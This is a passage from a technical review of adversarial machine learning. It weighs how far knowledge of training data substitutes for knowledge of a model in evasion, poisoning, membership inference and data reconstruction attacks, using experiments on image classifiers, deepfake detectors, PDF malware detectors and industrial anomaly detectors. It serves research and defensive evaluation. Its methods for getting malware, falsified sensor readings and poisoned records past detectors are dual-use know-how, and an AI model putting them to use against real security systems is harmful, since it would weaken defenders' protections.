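In the inner problem, the defender trains the detector on the real data D_tr plus the poison record x′. In the outer problem, the attacker chooses x′ to make the resulting detector do badly on clean data, D_val. The attacker's problem still depends on D_tr even when the current parameters are known, because the attacker needs to predict the parameters the detector will have after training on the poison.

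In the threshold example, suppose the attacker adds 100 files, each scoring 5σ above the average, to the defender's 10,000 harmless records. This raises the average, and so the threshold, by about 0.05σ. If the defender had only 1,000 records, the same files would raise both by about 0.45σ. An attacker who knows the threshold exactly but not the size of the training set could therefore misjudge the effect by a factor of nine.

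For ridge regression, one of the methods that Demontis and colleagues attack, the contributions of the model and the data separate neatly. Ridge regression chooses weights that minimise the squared errors plus a penalty λ‖w‖². Let A be the sum of xᵢxᵢᵀ over all training records, plus λ times the identity matrix. Leaving out the constant term, one poison record (x, y) changes the weights from w to

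w* = w + A⁻¹x (y − wᵀx) / (1 + xᵀA⁻¹x).

The factor y − wᵀx is the current model's error on the poison record, which an attacker who has w can compute. The matrix A determines how far and in which direction that error moves the weights, and it depends on the training data. The attacker needs A rather than the individual records, but with 5,000 features A has about 12.5 million distinct entries. An attacker could estimate it from similar data, scaled to the size of the defender's training set. For other learning algorithms, the formula in Demontis and colleagues replaces A with the second derivatives of the training loss, which also depend on the training records.

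### Membership inference

In membership inference, D is what the attacker wants to learn about. A simple method is to guess that a record x was in the training data if the model's loss on it is no higher than some cutoff τ. The attacker's problem is then to

maximise P(ℓ ≤ τ | x ∈ D) − P(ℓ ≤ τ | x ∉ D) over τ.

An attacker who has the model's parameters w can compute the loss on a record x, but a low loss is weak evidence by itself that x was used in training. Suppose the attacker guesses that every record with a loss below some cutoff was used in training, that 99 per cent of training records fall below the cutoff, and that training and unused records are equally common. If 98 per cent of unused records also fall below it, the attacker will be right only 50.5 per cent of the time. If only 60 per cent do, the attacker will be right 69.5 per cent of the time.

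The parameters don't supply the second percentage. To estimate it, the attacker needs records that the vendor didn't use, or surrogate models trained without x. The game that Salem and colleagues define allows for this by giving the attacker the data distribution and the training algorithm. So even a membership attacker with full knowledge of the model needs some knowledge of the data, though knowing similar records may be enough.

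### Using data to stand in for the model

An attacker who does not know w can instead solve the evasion problem for ŵ, the parameters of a surrogate model trained on similar data. For a linear detector, one can calculate exactly how much this substitution weakens the attack.

Let the detector's score be wᵀx + b, and suppose that it flags a file when the score is positive. With a budget of ε in Euclidean distance, an attacker who knows w does best to move the file directly against w, which lowers the score by ε‖w‖. An attacker who has only ŵ moves it against ŵ, and the true score falls by

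ε wᵀŵ / ‖ŵ‖ = ε‖w‖ cos θ,

where θ is the angle between the true and surrogate weights. At cos θ = 0.8, an angle of about 37 degrees, the attack achieves 80 per cent of the best possible reduction, so the attacker needs 1.25 times the change to get the same result. At cos θ = 0.5 they need twice the change. At zero the attack does nothing, and if the cosine is negative it makes the file look more malicious.

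The attacker doesn't know θ, so can't tell how much extra change to make. Suppose w and ŵ both have length 1, both models give the file a score of 2, and cos θ = 0.8. An attacker who stops when the surrogate's score reaches zero has made a change of size 2. The target's score has fallen by only 1.6, to 0.4, so the target still flags the file. Demontis and colleagues avoid this problem by using the permitted budget to make the surrogate as confident as possible in the wrong answer, because such attacks are known to transfer better than attacks that make the smallest sufficient change.

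A fairly poor estimate of the weights can be good enough. If ŵ equals w plus a perpendicular error e, then cos θ = 1/√(1 + ‖e‖²/‖w‖²), so an error three-quarters as long as w still gives a cosine of 0.8. If the error comes only from random sampling, four times as much data roughly halves its length, which raises the cosine to about 0.94 and reduces the extra change needed from 25 per cent to 7 per cent.

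Demontis and colleagues extend the calculation to nonlinear models by approximating the target's loss near x as linear, so the loss's gradient (the direction in which it rises fastest) replaces the weights. Gradient alignment is the cosine of the angle between the surrogate's gradient and the target's. It approximately equals the increase in loss from the transferred attack divided by the increase from an attack computed with the real parameters. The approximation is good when the change to x is small or the loss curves only slightly. The formula differs for other measures of the change's size, such as the number of features altered, but the idea is the same.

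In experiments on handwritten digits and Android malware, surrogates that were better aligned with the target produced attacks more like those computed on the target itself. Targets with large gradients were easier to attack, because a small change to the input moved their loss further. Surrogates whose loss varied a lot from one training sample to another were less useful for evasion, since an attack might exploit a peak in the loss that the target didn't have. This is why simple, strongly regularised surrogates usually worked better for evasion than complex ones, even against complex targets.

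How well poison transfers from a surrogate to the target depends on how closely the two models' gradients align, where each gradient is that of the loss on clean data with respect to the poison record. The best surrogates were generally about as complex as the target. In some cases, poison computed on a surrogate did more damage than poison computed on the target, because the surrogate was smoother and the search found a better solution on it. Perfect knowledge of the target can't make the best possible attack worse, but it doesn't guarantee that an attacker will find that attack.

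### Why separately trained models share weaknesses

Gradient alignment describes when attacks transfer, but it doesn't explain why two networks trained on different records should have similar gradients. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that the cause lies in the data. They define a feature as any function f that assigns a number to an input. With labels y of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label, meaning the average of y·f(x) is positive. It is robust if that average stays positive when an attacker makes the worst permitted change to every input. Some useful features predict the label well on ordinary inputs but aren't robust, because a tiny change to the input can reverse them. Standard training doesn't distinguish between the two kinds. Two models trained on separate samples from one distribution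 are therefore likely to rely on many of the same non-robust features, and an attack that reverses those features in one will work on the other.

To test this, they took CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, altered each training picture slightly so that a standard network put it in another class, and labelled it with that class. To a person, the new training set looked entirely mislabelled. Yet a fresh network trained on it classified 63.3 per cent of unaltered test pictures correctly, when guessing would give 10 per cent. The changes must have contained information useful for classifying unaltered pictures.

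The new labels in this version were random, and Gabriel Goh showed in *Robust Feature Leakage* that the small changes could then also introduce a little of the robust features. A second version avoided this by relabelling each class as another according to a fixed rule, so that the visible content of the pictures pointed to the wrong answer. The fresh network still got 43.7 per cent right. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on this second set, and the original network's attacks transferred most often to the architectures that learned most from it.

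If this explanation is right, an attacker with data from the right distribution can already find many of the target's weaknesses. But some weaknesses come from the individual network rather than the distribution. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built attacks that fooled one network while ten others trained for the same task still classified the picture correctly. These attacks succeeded 98.6 per cent of the time against the network they were built for and 0.8 per cent of the time against a newly trained one, compared with 99.6 and 52.1 per cent for standard attacks. A network trained on them, with the altered labels, learned almost nothing about ordinary pictures.

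In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) replied that they had never claimed that all attacks exploit useful features. They also took the result as support for their account of transfer, because the attacks that exploited no useful features were the ones that failed to transfer. Both sides can be right. An attacker needs access to the target model to find Nakkiran's "bugs", but anyone with suitable data can look for the brittle features.

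The bugs are more common when the attacker can make only small changes. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, trained four copies of a network that differed from the target only in their random starting point. They measured how much each successful attack on the target altered the copies' combined output, on a scale where 1 is the typical difference between real pictures of the two classes. When the attacker could change each pixel by up to 3/255 of its range, 39.6 per cent of successful attacks scored below 0.1, so they hardly affected the copies. At 8/255, only 0.2 per cent did. An attacker who has the training data and the algorithm but not the random starting point will therefore miss many of the smallest attacks, but few of the larger ones.

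Other replies concern how the model learns. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested the brittle features with methods that learn from unlabelled pictures, for instance by filling in hidden parts. On CIFAR-10, in the worst case among four learning methods, the robust features retained 79 per cent of the accuracy obtained from natural pictures, and the brittle ones only 31 per cent. Attacks transferred well between architectures trained on labelled pictures, but poorly between learning methods, even when the architecture was the same. Knowing the training data may therefore not help an attacker much without knowing how the model was trained.

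An attacker who knows the training data and method may still need to know the particular model. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) trained small networks to represent seven classes in only two internal dimensions. The classes necessarily overlapped, so evidence for one affected the scores of others, and attacks exploited this interference. When the inputs were independent, many arrangements of the classes worked equally well, and each training run produced a different one. Attacks then transferred between runs only 5 per cent of the time, even though the networks had the same architecture and learned from the same distribution. In a second comparison, also with a shared architecture and distribution, the inputs had strong correlations that forced the networks into nearly the same arrangement, and transfer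 rose to 98 per cent.

Data knowledge can therefore replace model knowledge only to the extent that the data determines what the model learns. The inputs in these toy experiments were artificial, and Stevinson and colleagues say that interference is a sufficient but not necessary cause of vulnerability. But they found that image classifiers trained from different random starting points developed similar patterns of interference, with visually similar classes close together. Real data seems to constrain training much more than independent random numbers do.

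### What queries reveal

An attacker who can query the target doesn't have to rely on surrogate data alone, because the target's answers reflect training records the attacker has never seen. If a linear detector reports exact scores, each query gives one equation in the unknown weights w and constant b. With d features, d + 1 suitable queries are enough to solve for all of them, so a detector with 5,000 features takes 5,001 queries. The attacker then no longer needs the training data D for evasion.

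Deep networks are harder to copy. Engstrom and colleagues point out that d + 1 labelled points may not be enough to recover one, and cite a failed attempt to reconstruct an image classifier from its predictions on random noise. But an evasion attacker doesn't need an exact copy, and can learn even from a model's mistakes. In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Eric Wallace showed that a network can learn from another network's wrong labels without any adversarial changes to the pictures. Engstrom and colleagues suggest that this could happen when, for example, a network associates green backgrounds with frogs and labels a horse on grass as a frog. A second network trained on such labels will learn the same association, and so will recognise some real frogs. In the same way, an attacker who submits their own files to a detector and trains a model on its verdicts can pick up patterns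 from the vendor's data without seeing any of it.

This route depends on how many queries the attacker can make, how detailed the answers are and whether the submitted files exercise the relevant parts of the detector. A defender can also add randomness to the answers or look for suspicious patterns of queries. Biggio and Roli considered it an open question how far randomness would hinder an attacker from training a good surrogate. Copying the model does not give the attacker a copy of the training data, since many different training sets could have produced the same answers.

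### From parameters back to records

Published parameters sometimes contain pieces of the training data in plain form. A radial support vector machine, for example, stores training records. In the random forests that Demontis and colleagues examined, the thresholds in each decision tree were values from the training set, so anyone who could read the trees could read those values.

In most neural networks the training data is less exposed, and an attacker has to work backwards from the model. Model inversion uses a model's outputs or parameters to infer what its training inputs were like, and may produce only a typical example of a class. Data reconstruction, or extraction, tries to recover the actual records. *Efficient Techniques for Data Reconstruction, with Finite-Width Recovery Guarantees* (2026) describes a method that needs only the trained parameters. For certain networks and kinds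 of training, the final parameters are a weighted sum of gradients, with one term for each training record "on the margin", or closest to the decision boundary. The attacker searches for a set of records that makes this sum equal the published parameters.

Each parameter supplies one equation, and each feature of each unknown record is one unknown. Reconstructing n records with d features each should therefore require the number of parameters, p, to be at least about nd. This is consistent with theory for a simplified type of network, where approximate reconstruction becomes possible when p grows in proportion to nd. In the 2026 experiments, reconstructions of 100 training records improved as the network became wider. By the nd estimate, reconstructing 100,000 files with 5,000 features each would require a detector with about 500 million parameters. A smaller detector might still leak some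 records, but probably not the whole collection.

An attacker can also train many small classifiers on known pictures, then train a second network to reconstruct the pictures from a classifier's parameters. In *Securing Transfer-Learned Networks with Reverse Homomorphic Encryption* (2025), the classifiers under attack were trained on only ten pictures each. When the attacker's own pictures came from a different collection and had randomly assigned labels, the attack still had a true-positive rate of 17.1 per cent and a false-positive rate of 4.4 per cent. False positives became more frequent with more training pictures per classifier.

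Knowing the target model's parameters seems to help an attacker reconstruct training data. The review *SoK: Data Reconstruction Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (2025) compared attacks that used the target's parameters with the same attacks on a surrogate model. The attacks that used the target's parameters did better, and the gap grew as the task became more complex. The review also found that the attacks recovered more than they could have filled in from similar data.

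But the attacker may need to know a good deal about the data beforehand. Training imposes conditions on a network's parameters, and an attacker can try to reconstruct the training records from them. According to *No Prior, No Leakage* (2025), accurate reconstruction also requires prior knowledge of the data domain, because the conditions alone don't necessarily reveal the records. When the attacker's starting guesses were far from the training data, the results were further from it too. The attack also became harder as the network came closer to satisfying the conditions exactly, although one might expect the conditions to be most informative then.

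The threshold example is an extreme case of this ambiguity. Its one learned parameter gives the exact average of the training scores, but countless sets of 10,000 scores have that average, and no amount of computation can determine which set was used. *On Reconstructing Training Data From Bayesian Posteriors and Trained Models* (2025) gives a general theorem on which features of the training data an attacker can recover from a given model. It also notes that the great majority of reconstruction research has been on image classifiers, where success means recovering the training images.

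For a malware detector that works on extracted features, even a perfect reconstruction of its training data would produce only lists of features, which are usually not enough to rebuild the files. Those lists could still help an attacker poison the detector, because retraining uses only features and labels.

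## Experiments that vary the attacker's data

An attack computed on a surrogate transfers to the target to the extent that the two models have learned the same things. Several groups have tested how much transfer depends on the attacker's data. Most used image classifiers, where the attacker already knows the features and can alter any pixel, so their results are a better guide to the value of data than to the difficulty of disguising a program.

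### Different records from one collection

In the simplest experiment, the attacker and the defender have different records from the same collection, and everything else is the same. Han and Rubinstein (2017), in *Adequacy of the Gradient-Descent Method for Classifier Evasion Attacks*, divided 50,000 handwritten digits from MNIST into five sets of 10,000 and trained a support vector machine on each with the same settings. Each model classified about 95 per cent of the test digits correctly. Attacks computed on one model always succeeded against that model, and 65 to 72 per cent of the time against the other four.

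Training a support vector machine has a single best solution, so anyone who repeats it with the same records and settings gets the same classifier. The 100 per cent figure therefore also applies to an attacker who has the training data and settings but has never seen the parameters. An attacker with equally good data but none of the defender's own records succeeds roughly a third less often.

These models used a narrow radial kernel, so each stored training record affects only nearby inputs. Attacks between linear models succeeded only 54 to 71 per cent of the time, although one might expect linear models to depend less on individual records and so agree more closely with one another. This may be partly because the linear models were weakly regularised; Demontis and colleagues found that strongly regularised surrogates usually worked better for evasion.

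Han and Rubinstein also used the five radial models as surrogates to attack a different type of classifier, a radial basis function network trained on the first of the five sets. The attacks succeeded 61 to 69 per cent of the time, compared with 74 per cent when the same method attacked the network directly. Not knowing the type of model therefore made little difference to the attacker's success, though both types are built from the same radial functions. In all the surrogate tests, the attack changed each digit in 15 steps and counted as a success if the target made a mistake within those steps. This scoring was generous, because a real attacker would have to decide when to stop.

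### Partly shared records and classes

Richards and colleagues varied how much the training data of a surrogate and a target neural network overlapped. The two models always had the same architecture and number of training images. The share of records in common was 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent, and on CIFAR-100 the share of classes in common ranged from 2 to 100 per cent. For each combination, they trained both models from scratch and repeated this five times with different random selections. The attacker couldn't query the target and had only one chance to attack.

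The percentage of shared records refers only to the classes that both models learned. If the models share half their classes and half the pictures in those classes, they have a quarter of their training pictures in common. Two models with "100 per cent shared data" can therefore have very few records in common if they share few classes.

They measured success as the fall in the target's accuracy on new pictures from the shared classes, not as the attack success rate. A fall from 80 to 50 per cent is a success of 30 points. The table shows how closely this measure followed each kind of overlap. Fashion-MNIST contains pictures of clothing, and Mini-ImageNet contains larger and more varied photographs than the CIFAR collections.

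| **Collection** | **Number of classes** | **Correlation of success with shared records** | **Correlation of success with shared classes** |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | −0.43 | 0.66 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 10 | 0.32 | 0.82 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 0.81 | −0.31 |
| Mini-ImageNet | 100 | 0.82 | 0.22 |

More knowledge did not always help the attacker. On CIFAR-10, attackers with none of the target's records did better than attackers with all of them. On CIFAR-100, attackers did better when their data shared fewer classes with the target's. Richards and colleagues have no theory to explain either result.

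The negative correlation on CIFAR-10 may be due to chance. If each correlation comes from 25 averages, as a five-by-five design would give, chance could easily produce anything weaker than about 0.4. The CIFAR-10 correlation is only slightly stronger than that, and the Fashion-MNIST correlation for shared records is weaker. The two correlations above 0.8 are much stronger evidence that shared records help. But a correlation doesn't measure the size of an effect, so 0.8 could accompany a rise of two points or of forty.

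The table also shows that the kind of overlap that matters more differs with the number of classes, though the odd signs can obscure this. The design combined every level of one kind of overlap with every level of the other, so the squared correlations give the proportion of the variation in success that each accounts for. In the two collections with ten classes, shared classes account for 43 and 67 per cent of the variation, and shared records for 19 and 10 per cent. In the two with 100 classes, shared records account for about two-thirds and shared classes for less than a tenth. One possible reason is that the collections with 100 classes have far fewer pictures of each class, so each picture has more influence on what the model learns about its class.

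Even where sharing records helped overall, attack success didn't rise steadily as more were shared. On Mini-ImageNet, sharing half the classes and three-quarters of the records gave a success of 35 points, more than any neighbouring combination.

### Variation between runs

On CIFAR-100 and Mini-ImageNet, repeated runs differed most when the models shared few classes. This is partly because success was averaged over the shared classes, and an average over two classes varies about five times as much as an average over fifty. But an attacker with only one chance still has to plan for an unlucky draw.

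Each new run changed the classes, the records and the networks' random starting weights together, so the results don't show how much of the spread each one caused. *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) isolates the starting weights by using 102 networks with the same architecture and the same CIFAR-10 training data. Two serve as surrogates and the other 100 as targets. The attacker knows the same things with either surrogate, so any difference between their results must come from chance in training.

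Richards and colleagues averaged the attack over many random selections of the surrogate's classes, hiding the other classes each time, so that it would not rely on classes the target might never have learned. On CIFAR-100 and Mini-ImageNet, the number of shared classes then made almost no difference to average success, and success rose smoothly with the share of records. A single run on part of the full ImageNet showed the same general trend.

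They argue that an attacker or defender can use this attack to test the case where the two models' training data share few classes and no records, and treat the result as a lower bound on success. The result only estimates that bound, because both models' pictures came from the same collection and a target trained on pictures from elsewhere could be harder to attack. The method also needs a classifier with many classes. It might suit a model that names malware families, but a two-class detector has no class that could usefully be withheld from the attacker.

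An attack can transfer even when the surrogate and target have no classes in common. *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer When the Source and Target Models Have No Label Space Overlap?* (2021) tested this on separate subsets of ImageNet classes, using attacks meant to produce a particular wrong answer. When the better of two attack methods pushed pictures towards the surrogate's "train" class, six target models classified an average of 44.8 per cent of them as "large vehicle". When it pushed pictures towards "boat", the targets classified only 6.3 per cent as "large vehicle", though they still misclassified 48 per cent of the pictures. An attacker may therefore not need the target's list of classes to cause a mistake, but causing a specific mistake requires a surrogate class closely related to the intended answer.

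All the results of Richards and colleagues come from very large changes to the pictures. Their attacker could alter each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, nearly ten times the larger limit in Crawford and colleagues' experiment. Such changes are easy to see, and random noise of that size might do some damage too, but Richards and colleagues don't report a comparison. Since small attacks more often work on only one network, the value of shared records could be quite different for an attacker who has to make subtle changes.

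### Data source, architecture and class balance

Richards and colleagues drew both models' data from a single collection, but most attackers would have to assemble their own. Alecci, Conti and colleagues (2023), in *Your Attack Is Too DUMB*, faced this problem when they tried to test large technology companies' commercial models and did not know what data to train a surrogate on. They varied dataset source, model architecture and balance, which give DUMB its name.

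The study built classifiers for three tasks: telling bicycles from motorbikes, cats from dogs, and men from women. For each task, it used one set of pictures collected through Bing and another through Google, with 10,000 kept from each after a check by hand. It trained three architectures (AlexNet, ResNet18 and VGG11) on each set at four class balances, from 50/50 to 20/80, which made 24 models per task. Each model served as both surrogate and target. The two can match or differ in picture source, architecture and class balance, which gives eight cases. The last column of the table is derived from this design.

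| **Case** | **Data source** | **Architecture** | **Class balance** | **Pairs of models per task** |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | Same | Same | Same | 24 |
| C2 | Same | Same | Different | 72 |
| C3 | Same | Different | Same | 48 |
| C4 | Same | Different | Different | 144 |
| C5 | Different | Same | Same | 24 |
| C6 | Different | Same | Different | 72 |
| C7 | Different | Different | Same | 48 |
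| C8 | Different | Different | Different | 144 |

The abstract mentions 14 attacks, but the method section lists 13. Seven of them use a model to compute changes, and six are simple distortions such as blurring the picture or covering part of it with a black square. Together they make 12,960 tests.

A mismatch in architecture hurt the attacker most. The computed attacks did better in the four cases with matching architectures, including the two where the data came from different search engines. When the architectures differed, most of them nearly always failed. The simple distortions, which need no surrogate, beat the computed attacks in 79, 81 and 101 of 336 comparisons on the three tasks, mainly when the architectures differed. An attacker with the wrong architecture might do better by ignoring the surrogate and covering part of the picture.

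Class balance also mattered, but much of its effect seems to come from the target's own balance rather than the attacker's ignorance of it. On the men-and-women task, when the target had trained on a 20/80 mixture, attacks on pictures of the rarer class worked well whatever the surrogate's balance, but disguising a picture of the more common class as the rarer one was extremely hard. The earlier two-class threshold example shows why. If harmless files outnumber malicious ones four to one, the threshold moves from the midpoint to about 1σ from the malicious average and 2σ from the harmless one, so the typical malicious file needs a smaller change to pass as harmless, even if the attacker doesn't know the ratio.

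The balance cases also vary the shared records, because Alecci and colleagues created imbalance by removing pictures of one class. A balanced training set has 7,000 pictures and a 20/80 set has 4,375 of the same pictures, so their data overlap is only 0.625. The missing records could explain some of the penalty for a different balance.

The evidence on data source is harder to interpret. In their section on its effect, Alecci and colleagues compare two cases: surrogates trained on Bing pictures and used against Google models, and the reverse. Both are mismatches, so the comparison can show whether the direction matters but not how much an attacker gains from having the right source. On the men-and-women task, attacks on the Google models worked better, but those models were already less accurate. For cats and dogs, Alecci and colleagues describe the two sets of results as almost overlapping,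 yet this is the task for which they report a statistically significant difference (p = 0.01).

### Deepfake detectors

Serrano, Umlil and Thomas (2026) applied four of the eight cases to five detectors of faked faces in *Deepfake detectors are DUMB*. They trained every model on FaceForensics++, a collection of real and manipulated videos, and allowed the attacker to change each pixel by at most 9/255 of its range. The strongest attack succeeded 99.6 per cent of the time when the attacker had the target model, and 89.8 per cent when the attacker had the same training data but a different architecture. The success rate of a weaker one-step attack fell from 71.7 to 56.5 per cent, and that of an attack designed for fake images fell from 85.8 to 59.9 per cent. These figures isolate the effect of not knowing the architecture, because the training data never changed.

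In the two cases labelled "cross-dataset", only the pictures under attack came from another collection, Celeb-DF-V2. The surrogates had still been trained on FaceForensics++, and in the first case the attacker also had the target model. The strongest attack succeeded 65.1 and 66.7 per cent of the time, and this lower success can't come from a lack of data knowledge. Serrano and colleagues conclude from such results that attackers don't need access to the defender's data distribution, but the experiment doesn't show how an attacker with different training data would do.

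### When the models have been hardened

Defenders often use adversarial training, which adds attacked examples to the training data so that the model learns to classify them correctly. When Richards and colleagues trained both the surrogate and the target this way, the target usually classified fewer attacked pictures correctly than an ordinary target did. The gap widened as the models shared fewer classes, reaching 5.9 percentage points, but was almost unrelated to the share of records they had in common.

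Richards and colleagues measure an attack's success by how far it lowers a model's accuracy, which can hide a hardened model's worse performance under attack. Suppose an attack lowers an ordinary model's accuracy from 70 to 40 per cent and a hardened model's from 60 to 38. The attack's success is 30 points against the ordinary model and only 22 against the hardened one, although the hardened model makes more mistakes under attack. Richards and colleagues found both lower attack success against hardened models and lower accuracy in those models.

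Their explanation is that adversarial training protects a model better against attacks based on its own classes and data than against attacks from a surrogate that has learned something different. But the attacker's model was also adversarially trained, which may have made the attacks stronger. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, trained 36 image models and found that attacks computed on adversarially trained surrogates transferred better than those computed on ordinary ones.

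The DUMB group's follow-up, *DUMB and DUMBer* (Marchiori, Alecci and colleagues, 2025), avoids this complication by keeping the surrogates ordinary and training the targets in ten ways, nine of them forms of hardening. With 24 surrogates and 240 targets for each task, the design has about 130,000 tests. It treats hardening as one more thing the attacker may not know about the target.

Serrano and colleagues also hardened only the targets, and their results support the idea that the protection depends on the training data. Their most varied hardening used all three attacks and all five architectures. On FaceForensics++, it cut average attack success from 85.7 to 5.2 per cent when the surrogate had the target's architecture, and from 68.7 to 6.2 per cent when it didn't. On Celeb-DF-V2, success rose slightly, from 53.0 to 57.3 per cent with the same architecture and from 55.8 to 57.0 per cent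 with a different one. Some of those successes may be ordinary detector errors, since the detectors were much less accurate on Celeb-DF-V2 even without an attack.

### Bayesian models

A Bayesian model assigns probabilities to a range of outcomes, and an attacker may want to change either its average prediction or its uncertainty. *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* includes two experiments where the attacker's knowledge is limited. The first is the regression experiment mentioned earlier, in which the attacker had substitute data and the wrong prior. This attacker tried to raise the average prediction from −0.5 to 3, and did much worse than a fully informed one only when the intensity (the size of the permitted change) exceeded 0.3.

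The gap probably opens at 0.3 because the fully informed attacker reaches the goal at roughly that intensity. That attacker can stop when the target model predicts exactly 3, whereas the other stops when the surrogate predicts 3, even though the target's prediction is different. However, with the model's stated coefficients, −1 and 2, a change of length 0.3 could raise the prediction by only about 0.7, so the experiment's intensities may not be on the scale that the paper describes.

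The attacker who had neither the data nor the prior never managed, at any intensity, to increase the model's uncertainty without changing its average prediction. A Bayesian model is usually most certain near its training records, so an attacker who wants to make it less certain needs some idea of where those records lie.

The second experiment tested different gaps in the attacker's knowledge separately. The target was a very small neural network that predicted the quality of wine from 11 measurements, and the attacker tried to raise the wine's estimated value from about 1.4 to 3. At an intensity of 0.5, an attacker with all the data but the wrong architecture did almost as well as one with full knowledge, and both reached the goal. An attacker with a third of the training data missed the goal by 0.73. Attackers who knew only seven of the measurements missed it by 0.43 if they had the most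 informative seven and by 1.36 if they had the least informative.

For this task, missing data weakened the attack more than the wrong architecture did, the reverse of what Alecci and colleagues found. The result comes from four attempts that differed only slightly in where the attacker's search began, so it doesn't show how much the outcome would have changed with another third of the data. It also depends on the attacker's aim. When the attacker tried to change the whole range of predictions, only the one with the seven least informative measurements did much worse.

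### Why the experiments rank data and architecture differently

| **Experiment** | **Same architecture, different or less data** | **Same data, different architecture** |
|---|---|---|
| Han and Rubinstein, radial models | Success falls from 100 to 65–72 per cent | Not reported separately |
| Richards and colleagues | Effect of shared records varies by collection | Not tested |
| Alecci and colleagues | Attacks do better than with different architectures | Most attacks nearly always fail |
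| Serrano and colleagues, strongest attack | Not tested | Success falls from 99.6 to 89.8 per cent |
| *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*, wine value | With a third of the data, misses by 0.73 | About as good as full knowledge |

Differences in architecture and differences in data have no common unit, so their ranking depends on which alternatives the researchers choose. For the linear detector from the previous section, suppose the wrong architecture adds an error three-quarters as long as the true weights, different data adds one a quarter as long, and the two errors are at right angles to each other and to the weights. The cosine between the surrogate's weights and the target's is then 0.78. Correcting the architecture raises it to 0.97, but correcting the data only to 0.80. If the two errors swapped sizes, the ranking would be reversed. A large mismatch in one respect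 can therefore make knowledge of the other look almost useless.

In the DUMB experiment, the difference in data was probably small. Bing and Google both find ordinary photographs of cats and dogs on the web. Alecci and colleagues removed duplicates within each collection, but they don't mention checking for pictures that appeared in both. Their three architectures differ widely in size, from 11 million to 132 million parameters. In the wine experiment, the attacker lost two-thirds of the data, while the architectures were alternative designs for a simple task with 11 inputs.

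Alecci and colleagues also fine-tuned their models, which normally means starting from published weights trained on a much larger collection. If they did so, models with the same architecture started from the same weights, and even models fine-tuned on different data sources shared most of their total training data. An attacker who matched the target's architecture would then also know something about its parameters. Richards and colleagues and Serrano and colleagues trained their models from scratch, so their surrogates did not have this advantage.

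The DUMB design has no case for an attacker who has the right data, architecture and balance but has to train a separate copy. It has only one model for each combination of these, so in C1 the surrogate and the target are the same model. In every other case, the target is a separately trained model that also differs from the surrogate in at least one of data, architecture and balance. Richards and colleagues include separately trained copies, at 100 per cent shared records and classes, but never vary the architecture. Measuring knowledge of models and knowledge of training data on the same scale would take several separately trained models for each combination of data and architecture.

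## Experiments on malware, network and industrial detectors

In the image experiments, the attacker could change any pixel. Someone attacking a security detector has to keep the program or network connection working, and can often change only part of the detector's input. Experiments with these restrictions are closer to real attacks, but many vary the restrictions and the attacker's knowledge together, so it is hard to tell how much each matters.

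### Early attacks on network and document detectors

In *Polymorphic Blending Attacks* (2006), Fogla, Lee and colleagues made malicious packets statistically resemble legitimate ones to evade intrusion detectors that learn only from normal traffic. The attacker mainly needs samples of the same normal traffic.

In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2017, first presented in 2013), Biggio, Corona and colleagues combined this idea with knowledge of the model. They attacked classifiers of PDF files, which often carry malware. They collected 500 malicious and 500 harmless files and trained each detector on a random half. The detectors counted about 100 keywords that describe a document's structure. The attacker could add up to 50 keywords to a malicious file but couldn't remove any, because deleting embedded objects tends to corrupt the file.

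Both attackers had the features and the type of classifier. The perfect-knowledge attacker also had the trained model, while the limited-knowledge attacker had neither the model nor any of its training files. The limited-knowledge attacker trained a surrogate on 100 files from the half of the data not used to train the detector, a fifth as many as the detector was trained on, and labeled them with the detector's verdicts.

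Adding five to ten keywords was almost always enough for an attacker with perfect knowledge to get a file past a linear support vector machine. Limited knowledge reduced the success rate only slightly. In Han and Rubinstein's experiment with handwritten digits, attackers without the defender's records lost about a third of their success. One reason for the difference may be that a linear detector gives each keyword the same weight in every file, so the surrogate only had to identify a few influential keywords correctly, whereas the digit classifiers used 784 pixels.

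The attacker gained little from seeing the detectors' outputs. Surrogates trained on the true labels did about as well as those trained on the outputs, because the detectors had classified almost every file correctly. But all the files came from one small collection, so the attacker's data matched the detectors' data unusually closely.

Biggio and colleagues also tested whether data helps an attacker who already has the model. Their attacks minimised

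F(x) = ĝ(x) − (λ/n) Σ k((x − xᵢ)/h).

Here ĝ(x) is the score that the real or surrogate model gives the altered file x, and a high score means malicious. The xᵢ are n harmless files the attacker has. The function k is large when x is close to xᵢ, and h sets how quickly k falls with distance. With λ = 0 the attacker uses only the model, while a larger λ also pulls x towards the harmless files.

Pulling the attack toward harmless files made it less successful against linear detectors, because following the detector's score alone was already the most direct route. Against neural networks the pull was essential, because it gave the attacker a direction to move in far from the decision boundary, where a network's score hardly changed. An attacker who followed the score alone often couldn't get started there, even with perfect knowledge of the model.

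In 2014, Šrndić and Laskov attacked PDFRate, which uses a random forest to detect malicious PDF files. According to *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems* (Erba, Taormina and colleagues, 2019), Šrndić and Laskov compared a gradient attack with a black-box attack that imitates harmless files, and discussed how well each worked for attackers with different knowledge. A random forest's score changes in jumps, so it has no gradient to follow. Even an attacker who has the forest must therefore compute a gradient attack on a smoother substitute. Biggio and Roli's "surrogate learner" category includes this case.

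### Sensor readings in water systems

Erba and colleagues studied attacks on industrial plants in which the attacker disturbs a physical process and falsifies sensor readings to hide the disturbance. Their main target was a detector based on an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input. The detector trains only on readings from normal operation, so it reproduces normal readings accurately and abnormal ones badly. It raises an alarm when the average squared error exceeds a threshold.

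They ran the same attacks on a simulated water network with 43 sensors and a year of normal readings, and on a real test plant in Singapore with 82 sensors and 14 days of normal readings. Without falsified readings, the detector's recall (the share of attack records it catches) was 0.60 on the simulated network and 0.68 on the real plant.

The attackers differed in what they knew about the detector:

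- The replay attacker sends old recordings of normal readings and knows nothing about the detector.
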